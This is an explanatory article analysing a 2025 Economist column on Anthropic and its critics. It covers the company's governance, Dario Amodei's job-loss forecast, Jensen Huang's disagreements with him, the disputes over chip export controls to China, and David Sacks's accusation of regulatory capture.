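# The Economist's 2025 column on Anthropic and its Silicon Valley critics

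## What the column says and when it appeared

"The dark horse of AI labs" is a column about Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude. The Economist, a British weekly, ran it in July 2025 in Schumpeter, its regular business column. Anthropic's leaders talk a great deal about the dangers of AI, and people in Silicon Valley mock them for it. Meanwhile, the company's sales to other businesses are growing very fast. The columnist thinks Anthropic's concern with danger helps those sales.

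The column names two critics, Jensen Huang and David Sacks. Huang runs Nvidia, whose chips most AI developers use to train their models. Sacks was then President Donald Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. The columnist contrasts them with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who gave an interview for the piece.

### The company and its vocabulary

Amodei and a group of colleagues left OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, over disagreements about safety, and founded Anthropic in January 2021. According to Contrary Research, the research arm of an investment firm, Amodei had been OpenAI's vice-president of research, and his sister Daniela, now Anthropic's president, had been its vice-president of safety and policy. Anthropic finished training the first version of Claude in the summer of 2022 but delayed its release, citing a need for more safety testing and a wish not to start a race.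 ChatGPT had already started one by the time Claude came out in March 2023.

Anthropic (2026) advertises "AI research and products that put safety at the frontier", the frontier being the most capable models of the day. The company's legal form reflects the same ambition. It is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh other things besides profit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document an American company files before it sells shares to the public, lists what they must balance: the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a specific public benefit. That benefit is the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term good. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) found that the 2021 certificate of incorporation had a slightly different aim, the "cultural,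 social and technological improvement of humanity", which later versions replaced with the long-term benefit.

The duty to balance is loose, because directors must weigh several interests but can decide how much weight to give each. The founders therefore also created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and hold a special class of stock that lets them elect a majority of the board. When Anthropic went public in 2026, the founders also took a single share carrying 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the choice of the remaining directors. At the time of the column, Anthropic was still a private company that depended on investors' money, and "dark horse", a contender few people expect much from, was a fair description. That description no longer fits. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026)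 put the proceeds of the November 2026 share sale at $81.3 billion, the most any company had ever raised in a first offering.

Readers of the column need to know two trade terms. Business-to-business (B2B) means selling to companies rather than private consumers. Much of Anthropic's B2B trade runs through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send text to Claude and get an answer back. The customer pays according to use. A software firm can use the API to build Claude into its product without its users visiting an Anthropic website.

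Annualised revenue, also called the run rate, is a recent month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a full year. Fortune (2026) gives Anthropic's as $4 billion in July 2025, or about $333 million a month. The figure is easy to misread as revenue already earned over a year. If a company's monthly sales climb evenly from $100 million in January to $333 million in July, its July run rate is $4 billion, but it has taken in only about $1.5 billion since New Year. A fast-growing company's run rate will be well above anything in its past accounts. It also depends on the assumption that customers who pay by use will keep using the product at the same rate.

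Scaling laws describe the regular improvement of AI models as developers add computing power and training data. Amodei, his co-founder Jared Kaplan and others measured the effect at OpenAI in 2020. They found that a language model's prediction error falls roughly in proportion to C<sup>−0.05</sup>, where C is the computing power used in training. Ten times the computing power therefore cuts the error by about 11%, and another 11% cut takes ten times as much again. On this account, progress is predictable but very expensive, and both points matter to the column.

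"Doomer", finally, is a disparaging word for someone who warns of grave harm from AI. Hardly anyone uses it of himself.

### The date

The column is on page 63 of the print edition of 26 July 2025. The Straits Times, a Singapore newspaper, reprinted it on 25 July, the day before the cover date. This was possible because The Economist puts each issue online before its cover date.

The column's references to current events narrow the date further. It mentions a memo about investors in the Gulf, which the technology magazine Wired had reported on 21 July. Another reference places the column on the eve of Trump's AI Action Plan, the administration's programme for AI policy. Andrews, in *White House unveils AI Action Plan*, dates the plan to 23 July, and the White House's press release of 24 July, *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025), is consistent with that date.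 The column therefore describes the state of affairs on about 22 July 2025.

Copies on other websites carry later dates. For that reason people sometimes take the column for an article of January 2026.

A reader who mistakes the column for a report from 2026 will be puzzled by how small Anthropic's revenue is and how mild its quarrel with Washington seems. In the summer of 2025, Amodei and the administration had already annoyed each other, but the government did not take measures against the company until later.

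### The argument in order

The columnist begins with the snarky jokes that Anthropic's reputation as a do-gooder invites in Silicon Valley, then briefly mentions two prominent critics: Huang, who disagrees with Amodei on practically everything, and Sacks, who objects to doomers. Amodei dismisses both.

The column opens with Huang's and Sacks's attacks on Amodei, which are on the public record, and Amodei's dismissal, which comes from his own interview. The dismissal shows how he wished to appear under attack, but it cannot settle who was right, because the columnist doesn't present any argument from the critics for him to answer.

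The columnist then turns from the mockery to Anthropic's business, reporting that its sales to companies are growing fast, with much of that revenue coming through the API. This is the most solid part of the piece. It also explains the title, since anyone who judged AI companies by how famous their chatbots were would have put OpenAI far ahead and might have missed how much Anthropic was selling to companies.

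The column next argues that Anthropic's concern for safety, which technologists mock, also attracts cautious buyers. The reasoning is that a bank or hospital that uses an AI model in its operations will have to answer for what the model does, so it should prefer a supplier that works to make its models reliable and prevent misuse. Fortune's *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*, a profile of the company, later made much the same connection.

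Here the columnist has moved from reporting to inference. Anthropic stresses safety and businesses buy its models, but that doesn't show that they buy them because of the safety. They might find that Claude writes better computer code, or that it costs less for a given job. To tell these explanations apart, we would need to know what customers compared before they signed, and how they would have chosen between two equally capable models. The safety explanation flatters Anthropic, so Amodei has an obvious reason to favour it, but it could still be true.

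The cost of training complicates this argument. If models improve along the scaling laws, a developer that wants to stay at the frontier must pay for a much larger training run each time, and even fast-growing sales from the new model arrive only after that money is spent. Anthropic was in this position in July 2025. It had never had a profitable quarter, since Fortune still described it in June 2026 as on course for its first.

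The column treats Amodei's memo on Gulf investment mainly as evidence of how much pressure the cost of training puts on a company with principles. In the memo, which Wired obtained, he told his staff that Anthropic would seek investment from the Middle East, and he conceded that the money might enrich dictators. The memo is good evidence because he wrote it for his employees, not for the press. Kurko (2025), in *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment*, called the decision an "ethical reversal", and Futurism criticized it in *So Much for Ethical AI*.

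Anthropic answers the charge of hypocrisy with the "race to the top", its claim that its safety practices push rival developers to adopt similar ones. If Anthropic tests its models for some danger and publishes the method, and customers or recruits come to expect such tests, other developers have to follow. Anthropic has to stay at the frontier to have this influence, because rivals are unlikely to copy a laggard. Staying there takes computing power, which takes capital, and a great deal of capital is in the Gulf. Someone who accepts each step can regard the memo as a painful consequence of the mission, while someone who doubts that rivals follow will see only a company that took the money because it needed it.

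The column relies on the word of Amodei and his company for its claim about a race to the top. The claim is hard to check from the column alone, because rivals might have adopted safety practices under pressure from governments or after accidents of their own, and the columnist offers no way to separate those causes from Anthropic's example.

The column next covers chip sales to China. Amodei wants the US government to keep its export controls on advanced AI chips, which limit their sale abroad, because he fears what an authoritarian rival would do with powerful AI. Huang sells the chips and has lobbied for permission to sell them in China. This is the only point where the columnist connects a critic's views to his commercial interests, and the connection makes the disagreement mentioned earlier look less like a difference of philosophy.

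This position is in some tension with the Gulf memo, because Amodei would deny chips to one authoritarian government while accepting investment from others. One possible defence is that a shareholder without control gets a return, whereas a buyer of chips gets the means to train its own models. But that defence depends on the investors never gaining influence over the company, and a company that repeatedly needs cash has reason to keep its backers happy.

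The column ends with Ravi Mhatre of Lightspeed Venture Partners, one of Anthropic's big investors, who predicts that the company's attention to safety will benefit it once AI models go badly wrong somewhere. The ending is effective because it suggests that the people mocked as do-gooders will look shrewd after the first disaster. But Mhatre's firm stood to gain if others believed his forecast, which nobody could test in July 2025. A disaster might also frighten customers away from all AI models, including Anthropic's, instead of sending them to the most careful supplier.

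### The hostility without a theory

The columnist never explicitly explains why anyone is hostile to Anthropic. He or she opens with the snark, briefly quotes the two critics, and moves on to the sales figures. Readers have to infer the reasons from details scattered through the text, four of which are useful.

One reason for the mockery is Anthropic's do-gooder image. By presenting itself as the responsible developer, the company implies that others are less responsible. People who work for those others may well resent this, and they will enjoy any sign that Anthropic doesn't live up to its claims. This explains the tone of the mockery and the glee over the Gulf memo, but it does less to explain why a chief executive and a White House adviser joined in.

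Amodei's warnings about jobs are more specific. In an interview, Big Technology, an industry newsletter, asked him about a year of public quarrels, including the reaction to his prediction that AI could soon eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs. Such a warning is awkward for competitors. If the head of one AI company tells the public that the product will put their children out of work, the heads of the others must either agree or explain why he is wrong. The warning is also a problem for Nvidia, though less directly, because its revenue depends on governments and companies continuing to welcome AI.

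Washington's tone on AI had also changed. Andrews described the Action Plan as part of a marked shift towards American dominance in AI and against barriers to the technology, with another attempt to stop individual states from passing their own AI laws. Amodei had already argued in the New York Times against a ten-year moratorium on AI regulation, which put him at odds with the administration on a question it cared about in the month it published the plan. Huang was in favour with the administration, and the White House press release quoted him as calling Trump America's "unique advantage".

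The dispute over chips is the simplest of the four because it involves a definite sum of money. Every export control Amodei supports closes off some of Nvidia's market. Big Technology reports that Huang publicly rebuked him for calling for controls.

These details suggest several causes. Chip sales explain much of Huang's irritation, but Sacks did not sell chips, and the politics of regulation better explains his hostility. Silicon Valley's ordinary jokes need only a company with a high opinion of its own purpose. By calling all of this snark, the columnist makes the hostility look more uniform and somewhat more frivolous than it was.

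### What the columnist leaves out

The largest gap is the critics' reasoning. Huang and Sacks each had an argument. A reader can examine the claim that AI will create more work than it destroys, or that safety rules will mostly protect the companies that help write them. With only a phrase from each man, a reader can't tell whether Amodei's dismissal was justified.

The columnist also covers interests unevenly, mentioning Huang's lobbying but not asking what else the critics stood to gain or lose. That question is a natural one for Sacks, who came to the White House from venture capital. It applies equally to Amodei, whose company might benefit from rules that its smaller competitors would struggle to meet. The answers wouldn't refute what any of the men said, but they would help a reader decide how much independent support to look for before believing them.

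The column also leaves out critics who think Anthropic is too lax, many of whom worry about AI at least as much as Amodei does. Some argue that the founders' research sped up the development of AI from the beginning and that the safety reasons they gave for it were poor. In their view, the "race to the top" has still been a race to develop AI, and Anthropic has contributed to it. Others have protested outside the offices of AI companies, including Anthropic's, and want governments to ban the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. These critics see Anthropic's sales growth as more money to build the technology they fear, not as vindication.

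## Jensen Huang on job losses and chips for China

Jensen Huang thought Anthropic's warnings were overblown, unlike the critics who find the company too lax. He disagreed with Amodei about how many jobs AI will destroy and about whether American companies should sell AI chips to China. His remark that he disagrees with almost everything Amodei says, which Schumpeter quotes, came out of the argument about jobs. By then Nvidia and Anthropic had been arguing about chips for six weeks.

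### The forecast and Huang's reply

Amodei made his forecast in an interview that Axios, an American news site, published on 28 May 2025. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, he said AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10-20% within one to five years, but he gave no probability. He described mass unemployment as part of one possible scenario, in which cancer is cured, the economy grows by 10% a year and a fifth of people have no job.

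The article also explains how this might happen. AI models improve until they can do whole office tasks instead of just helping with them. Governments say little and most workers pay no attention. Employers then notice the savings, and many of them, at about the same time, stop opening new positions, stop replacing people who leave and finally replace their existing staff. If that is right, the employment figures could look ordinary until shortly before they collapse, which makes the forecast hard to test early.

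Amodei knew that sceptics would call his warning hype for his own product, and he asked them to consider what would follow if it were true. He also suggested a "token tax", under which the government would collect and redistribute perhaps 3% of what an AI company earns from the use of its models. He pointed out that the tax was against his own economic interest.

Huang answered a question about the forecast on 11 June at a press briefing at VivaTech, a technology fair in Paris. Nolan (2025), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says he disagrees with almost everything*, reports that Huang said Amodei believed AI was so scary that only Anthropic should build it, so expensive that nobody else should, and so powerful that everyone would lose their jobs. Huang added that the last belief explained why Anthropic thought it should be the only company building AI. He said safe development has to happen "in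 the open", rather than behind closed doors where outsiders must take the developer's word for it. He also said that everybody's job will change and some will disappear, but that many new ones will appear because companies hire more people when they become more productive.

An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei had never claimed only Anthropic could build safe and powerful AI. He had called for a national transparency standard for all AI developers, including Anthropic, and he stood by his warnings about entry-level jobs.

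The denial seems fair. In the Axios interview, Amodei asks other AI companies to warn the public and share data about how workers use their models, which he would be unlikely to do if he wanted those companies to stop. Huang took the warning as a sign that Amodei wanted a monopoly, much as David Sacks did when he accused Anthropic of regulatory capture. Huang also exaggerated the forecast, which covered half of entry-level white-collar jobs rather than everyone's job.

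His point about openness is better. A developer that tests its own models in private can miss faults, or play them down, and outsiders have no way of knowing. But "in the open" can mean publishing test results, which is roughly what Anthropic's transparency standard would require, or publishing the model itself, so that anyone can examine and run it. If only the test results are published, the public still has to rely on the developer's reports. Publishing the model allows real scrutiny, but nobody can recall it if it turns out to be dangerous, and Huang didn't say how he would deal with that.

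### Do productive companies hire more?

Huang's main answer to the forecast is his claim about hiring, and simple economics shows when it holds. Suppose AI lets each worker produce *g* times as much, and competition forces companies to pass the whole saving on to customers, so the price falls to 1/*g* of its old level. Customers then buy more, by an amount that depends on the price elasticity of demand, *ε*, which is roughly the percentage rise in sales for each 1% cut in price. If *ε* is constant, sales grow by a factor of *g*<sup>*ε*</sup>. Each unit needs 1/*g* as much labour, so employment changes by a factor of *g*<sup>*ε*−1</sup>.

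If productivity doubles, employment rises by about 41% when the elasticity is 1.5 but falls by about 29% when it is 0.5. So Huang's "whenever" is too strong. American farms became vastly more productive during the twentieth century and now employ far fewer people, because people can eat only so much. Huang's claim is more plausible if he meant the whole economy, since most families who left the land did find other work. But that move took generations, and Amodei was talking about five years.

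The two men's views were also closer than Huang's remark implies. Thubron recalls in *Jensen Huang hits back at Anthropic CEO's warning* that Huang said more than once in 2024 that generative AI would make learning to program less important, and that young people should study subjects like biology or farming. That is a forecast that AI will take over work junior employees do, though Huang expected them to find something else to do. By May 2026 he was also criticizing the warnings themselves. Fortune reported that he accused some chief executives of having a "God complex" and argued that their talk of an AI apocalypse could create shortages of critical workers.

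### The labour market so far

The evidence most awkward for Amodei comes from his own company. In July 2026 Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, published an essay drawing on 18 months of the company's research. *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained* (Lichtenberg, 2026) summarises the essay, which found no material rise in American unemployment due to AI. The unemployment rate was 4.2% in June, there were about as many job openings as unemployed people, and the share of people of prime working age with a job was close to its highest in decades.

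These totals can't show AI's effect, because a strong economy might hide the damage. McCrory therefore also compared occupations in which people use Claude to automate a large share of tasks with those in which they automate few. A general slowdown should hurt both groups, so if unemployment rose faster in the first, AI would be a likely cause. He found no such difference. He attributes this to AI's "stubbornly jagged" abilities: every occupation the Labor Department lists includes tasks Claude can't handle, and people still have to direct complex work and catch mistakes.

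This is good evidence against the idea that AI had already replaced large numbers of experienced workers. It is weaker evidence about beginners, the people Amodei's forecast is about. American surveys classify unemployed people by their last job, so a graduate who has never had one can't be in either group.

The picture is worse for young workers. McCrory noted that hiring of young workers into exposed jobs had softened over the previous year. *Anthropic Study Finds No AI Job Losses Yet* (Hisokawa, 2026) reports that an earlier Anthropic study found hiring of people aged 22 to 25 into highly exposed occupations was about 14% below its level before ChatGPT. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford University, puts unemployment among new graduates at 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points in three years, and finds some evidence that AI is reducing demand for young white-collar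 workers.

AI may not be the main reason hiring has weakened. The Roosevelt Institute's *The AI Job-Pocalypse Hasn’t Happened* (2026) attributes this to a broad economic slowdown. The think-tank found that seasonal hiring of teenagers, which AI hardly affects, had slowed too. If employers are hiring fewer people for summer jobs, it isn't surprising that they are also hiring fewer junior analysts. A broad slowdown doesn't by itself explain why hiring should weaken particularly in occupations exposed to AI, but young people applying for office jobs may be the first to suffer when employers become cautious.

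Payroll records don't show a collapse in employment either. GPA's *Researchers find no notable AI-related rise in unemployment* (2026) describes work by the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, who analysed the records of 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. American employment had grown by around 6% since late 2022, and employment in the occupations most exposed to AI had also grown.

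The weak hiring of young workers is the evidence closest to the pattern Amodei described, because he expected the trouble to start with companies not hiring. But the 14% figure compares hiring with the period before ChatGPT's release, so it doesn't show when the fall began. If part of the fall came in the first months after the release, when very few companies could have replaced anybody with AI, that part must have another cause.

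These effects are also small compared with the forecast. The American labour force is about 170 million people, so unemployment would rise from 4.2% to 10% only if roughly 10 million more people were unemployed. Even if AI put 1.5 million people out of work, the rate would rise by less than one percentage point.

### How Amodei's position moved

Amodei has given more than one version of the forecast. In January 2026 he repeated it in an essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, and added a theory. Amodei thinks AI differs from earlier machines because it is a "general labor substitute for humans". A loom replaced weavers, who could learn another trade. If AI can learn the other trades too, taking over less skilled work first and then more skilled work, displaced workers may have no other jobs to move into. He warned of a lasting underclass without jobs or on very low wages.

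In May, Amodei sounded much more like Huang. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, reports that he invoked the Jevons paradox on stage with Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, at an Anthropic event about financial services in New York. The paradox is named after the Victorian economist who noticed that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. If AI automates 90% of a job, Amodei said, everyone does the remaining 10%, which expands to fill the working day and makes each person about ten times as productive.

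He linked this with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science that the slowest part of a process limits the speed of the whole. If AI does a share *p* of a job instantly and at no cost, a worker who spends all his time on the rest can produce 1/(1−*p*) times as much. That is ten times as much at 90% and a hundred times at 99%. Whether employers then want more workers or fewer depends on demand, as in the calculation above. But the argument fails at 100%, because there is nothing left for the worker to do. The optimistic story therefore requires that there be some part of each job AI cannot do, and the January essay casts doubt on this.

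Amodei also cautioned that AI was moving faster than earlier technologies, and that straining a system more than usual might bring "this big disruption". Lichtenberg offers two explanations for the softer tone. Amodei may have changed his mind on the evidence, or talk of a bloodbath may have become too damaging for a company that was suing the Pentagon and dealing with difficult regulators. The occasion suggests another motive, since it is hard to sell AI to banks while telling their junior staff that it will take their jobs.

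But in June Amodei changed his tone again, arguing that significant and lasting job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology" and calling for wage insurance and a universal basic income. In a policy essay from the same month, he wrote that the measures safety advocates had pushed for so far, including collecting data on AI's effects on work, were "not enough". He is probably unsure which of the two effects will be stronger, and stresses one or the other depending on the audience. If he had softened his forecast in May to please customers and officials, it is hard to see why he would have taken it back a month later.

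The earliest date in Amodei's forecast has passed without unemployment getting close to 10%, so the fast version of the forecast was wrong. The slower version could still prove right, because the five-year window runs until May 2030. McCrory said only that he did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year, and he accepted that the outlook could change if AI began to automate innovation itself. Models are also much better now than when Amodei spoke, and companies usually take time to reorganise around a new tool.

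In 2030 people may still disagree about whether Amodei's prediction came true. No official statistic counts "entry-level white-collar jobs", so someone will have to decide which jobs to include before judging whether half have gone. A recession could push unemployment to 10% even if AI contributed little. And because Amodei said only that this "could" happen, he can say he was right to warn people whatever happens.

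### The quarrel over chips

Since October 2022 the US government has required licences to sell the most powerful AI chips to China. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration went further with the "Diffusion Rule", which sorted countries into three tiers: close allies that could buy chips almost freely, a large middle group that faced limits, and adversaries such as China that faced strict controls. The rule was due to take effect on 15 May.

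Anthropic's *Securing America's compute advantage*, published on 30 April 2025, urged the government to keep and tighten the rule. The rule let middle-tier countries buy up to 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $40 million, without a licence. Anthropic wanted a lower limit because a smuggler could make several purchases just below the existing one. It also asked for more enforcement funding and for agreements that would let middle-tier countries with secure data centres buy more chips.

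Anthropic's main argument in the submission was that computing power doubles every two years, so a country stuck with old chips falls further behind each year and could face training costs ten times as high by 2027. At that rate a tenfold gap takes about 6.6 years to open, so the figure fits a country still using chips from 2020. The age of the chips on sale matters a great deal, because a country with chips from 2024 would be only three years behind in 2027, and its costs would be less than three times as high. Both estimates assume that China's own chipmakers make no progress.

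Nvidia attacked an anecdote rather than answering that argument. Anthropic had written that smugglers hid processors in artificial baby bumps and packed them alongside live lobsters. In *Nvidia slams Anthropic for telling ‘tall tales’*, Nolan (2025) quotes a spokesperson who said American firms should innovate rather than "tell tall tales" about large, heavy and sensitive electronics. Nvidia also accused Anthropic of trying to manipulate regulators to win at AI, and said China already had half of the world's AI researchers. Anthropic replied that national security mattered more than any one company's interest, and that shell companies and smuggling were well documented.

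Both sides were partly right about the lobsters. The National's *How lobsters and prosthetic baby bumps entered the AI chip export debate* (2025) traces the anecdotes to a 2022 story on Wccftech, a hardware news site, and Thubron notes that Chinese customs had documented the cases, so they weren't invented. But Wccftech's *NVIDIA's Chips Have Been Smuggled to China Through Live Lobsters* says that such incidents mostly involved parts for consumer PCs. Anthropic weakened a serious argument by using these examples, because a rack of AI servers is too large to smuggle this way.

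The serious claim was that AI chips were reaching China in bulk through other countries. Huang went further than his spokesperson by saying he saw no evidence of this, as Droulers (2025) reported on 17 May in *Nvidia CEO sees no evidence of AI chip diversion into China*.

### From the H20 to the end of sales

The Trump administration withdrew the Diffusion Rule in May 2025. In April it had stopped sales to China of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to stay within the American limits, but it allowed them again in July, according to Becher in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. The April ban was expensive for Nvidia, which took a $4.5 billion charge related to the H20, according to Fintool, a financial data firm.

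Amodei called the July decision "an enormous geopolitical mistake". About a week later, Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* praised much of the administration's programme but repeated that strict export controls were crucial.

In August Trump added the condition that Nvidia and its competitor AMD hand over 15% of their revenue from these sales. In *Trump’s AI chip deal with Nvidia and AMD sets a dangerous precedent* (2025), Chatham House doubts that the H20 would do much for Chinese AI, so "enormous" was probably an exaggeration at this stage. Chatham House worried more about the precedent, and rightly, because a 15% payment doesn't make a chip less dangerous to national security, and there is no reason to restrict a chip that poses no danger.

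At the end of 2025 Trump next agreed to let Nvidia sell China a much better chip, the H200. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic boss Dario Amodei slams Trump over ‘crazy’ decision* (2026) puts the government's share at 25%. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January, Amodei said the sales would have "incredible national security implications". Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026) quotes him as saying, "It's a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea." The analogy is poor because a data centre, unlike a nuclear weapon, has thousands of uses, most of them harmless. But his alarm made more sense than it had in July, because the H200 would have cut several years from the gap Anthropic wanted to preserve.

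The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees the bureau responsible for export licences, pressed his staff to approve sales of the H200 chips faster. But *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived. The obstacle was now the Chinese government, which granted import licences case by case. The first deliveries to the Chinese companies ByteDance and Tencent came in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) adds that the US was thought to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. James argues that Chinese chips had taken over the market by then.

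Sales did pick up briefly. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in Nvidia's third quarter. At the price Anthropic gave for the H100, which is similar to the H200, that would pay for about 100,000 chips, which is no longer a trivial number. But Nvidia announced on 17 November that it had stopped shipping them.

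Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, disagreed publicly with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about AI's effect on jobs. In May 2025 Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. Huang said the following month that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei says. The two companies also disagreed about chip exports to China, which Anthropic wanted restricted more tightly and Huang wanted to continue.

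In the same week the government also moved to stop Chinese companies from using chips they can't import by renting them over the internet from data centres abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced the rule. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), data centres that provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China now need a licence for advanced American chips. Exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand also need one, unless the buyer is an American company. The rule took effect on 19 November. It is separate from the Diffusion Rule but addresses the leak of chips through third countries, which Anthropic had raised in its submission. By then the government had also used its export powers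 against Anthropic's own models.

### Would the controls work?

Anthropic and Nvidia agreed that America should lead in AI. They disagreed about what chip sales do to that lead.

Anthropic's fullest statement of its position is a May 2026 paper that describes two scenarios for 2028, one in which America has a commanding lead in AI and one in which China is level. Anthropic argues that AI will soon be powerful enough to help governments repress their citizens on an unprecedented scale and to shift the balance of power between countries. It says chips are the most important ingredient and American companies design the best ones, so the American government can slow China down by withholding them. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment* highlights the paper's projection that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, would reach only 4% of Nvidia's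 total computing capacity in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

Huang argued that America can't control demand. If Nvidia stays out of China, he told Congress in 2025, Chinese customers will buy from Huawei, which will use the money to improve its chips and then sell them around the world. Software also matters, because programmers write for the chips they have, and a country full of programmers who use Nvidia's tools will keep buying its chips. In April 2026 he was still saying that giving up the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country".

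Huang has some independent support. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* argues that the harder it becomes for China to buy American chips, the more it will invest in making its own. *Back to the Future*, by the research firm Rhodium Group, agrees that the 2022 controls "turbocharged" China's drive for self-reliance. But it also concludes that Beijing, having decided to become independent, was unlikely to let its companies depend on American chips again just because Washington had changed its mind.

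The H200 episode supports Rhodium's view. Washington offered a good chip, and China turned away most of the deliveries. Huang could answer that he had warned of this, and that China would still be a loyal customer if America had never imposed controls. That may be true, but it concerns what America should have done in 2022. By 2026 Nvidia could no longer keep China dependent by selling it chips, because China did not want to be dependent.

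The controls may not have achieved what Anthropic hoped for. Anthropic calls them "incredibly successful", but admits that Chinese laboratories have built models close to the American ones. Scaling laws partly explain this. With the exponent that Amodei and his colleagues measured, a laboratory with a tenth of the computing power has a prediction error only about 12% higher. That difference can significantly affect what a model can do, but better methods can make up some of it.

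Anthropic instead says that Chinese developers get round the controls by smuggling chips, renting them abroad and using distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a larger one. Testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) described distillation as a way for China's laboratories to make up for their lack of chips. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which America has never allowed Nvidia to sell to China. An export lawyer told the site that the training may have happened in data centres outside China. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that members of Congress are asking whether officials mishandled an investigation into the diversion of chips through Singapore. These reports undercut Huang's claim in 2025 that there was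 no evidence of diversion.

Still, Anthropic's reasoning is somewhat too convenient. The company can take Chinese models falling behind as a sign that the controls work, and Chinese models keeping up as a sign that the controls leak and the government must tighten them. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, from a newsletter on Chinese AI, compares this attitude to religious faith and accuses the company of ignoring contrary evidence. "Dogma" is a little harsh, because Anthropic does cite facts that one can check, for example that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, has described the lack of chips as its main constraint. But Anthropic should say in advance what would change its mind, and the November rule offers a test. If the rule really cuts off rented chips, and Chinese models are still just as close to the American ones in two years, chips probably matter less than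 Anthropic thinks.

After Anthropic built Mythos, an unusually powerful model, Huang also argued that America should talk to China about using AI safely. The Star's *Nvidia’s Huang says Mythos shows need for US-China AI dialogue* (2026) quotes him as saying it was essential for the two countries to try to agree on "what not to use the AI for". Such talks are sensible, but they aren't a reason to sell China chips. America and the Soviet Union negotiated limits on nuclear weapons while America restricted the sale of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc. At most, one could argue that export controls sour relations and make an agreement harder to reach.

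### What each side stood to gain

Nvidia has an obvious financial interest. The bank Jefferies estimates that the latest rule could cut the company's data-centre revenue next year by between $44 billion and $62 billion, although Kress said that demand for newer chips would make up for the loss. Nvidia also sells to Anthropic's competitors.

Anthropic has a less obvious interest of its own. Chinese developers offer cheap models that compete with Claude, and more chips would help them do so better. Chips that don't go to China may also become available to American buyers, including Anthropic, which always needs more of them. The forecast about jobs has some commercial value too, because a bank may want to buy a product that can replace half of its trainees.

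The two companies are also partners. In November 2025 Nvidia pledged to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. Two months later Amodei attacked Nvidia's sales to China in Davos, and eWeek's *Davos 2026* (2026) called it unusual to rebuke one's own investor. In March 2026 Huang said the investment would probably be Nvidia's last in the company. Amodei evidently wasn't saying what this investor wanted to hear, which is slight evidence that he was sincere, though not that he was right.

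Nvidia's and Anthropic's interests in export controls don't refute their claims either. Nvidia gains if people believe that the controls help Huawei more than they hurt China, and Anthropic gains if people believe the opposite. One of these beliefs may well be true, regardless of which company benefits from it. If an interest were enough to refute a claim, we would have to reject both and would learn nothing about export controls.

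A speaker's interests matter more when others can't easily check the claim. Anyone can look up whether China accepted the H200 or whether unemployment has reached 10%, but few outsiders could check in May 2025 whether Nvidia's chips were ending up in China. Huang was better placed than most to find out, but he also had billions of dollars at stake. The same caution applies when Anthropic reports that Chinese laboratories are copying its models.

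## David Sacks and the charge of a doomer campaign

David Sacks accused Anthropic of frightening people on purpose, a graver charge than Huang's, which was mostly that the company was wrong about jobs and chips. Sacks made his charge in several forms between May 2025 and August 2026. Some of them amount to a conspiracy theory, but the accusation of regulatory capture is precise enough to test. Regulatory capture means that a company shapes rules to benefit itself and burden its competitors, and the rules Anthropic has backed are public.

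### The adviser and his podcast

Sacks was an early executive at PayPal and later a venture capitalist. He co-hosts All-In, a podcast in which technology investors discuss business and politics. Trump chose him in December 2024 to advise on AI and cryptocurrency, a job the press calls "czar".

Sacks took the post as a special government employee, a status for outside experts who work for the government for no more than 130 days, and stayed at his firm, Craft Ventures. Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator, questioned how he counted the days. Senator Warren's office (2025) calculated that he would have reached the limit on 25 July 2025 if he had worked every business day. Craft Ventures said he split his weeks between Washington and Silicon Valley to stay under it. His role at Craft gave him an interest in the dispute, because the firm invests in technology startups and his main complaint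 about Anthropic was that it harmed them.

Sacks left the post in March 2026. Reuters reported that his time as a special employee had ended and that he would join the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. He co-chairs the council with Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, according to Mitchell (2026) in *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar*. He therefore still advises the president but no longer has particular responsibility for AI.

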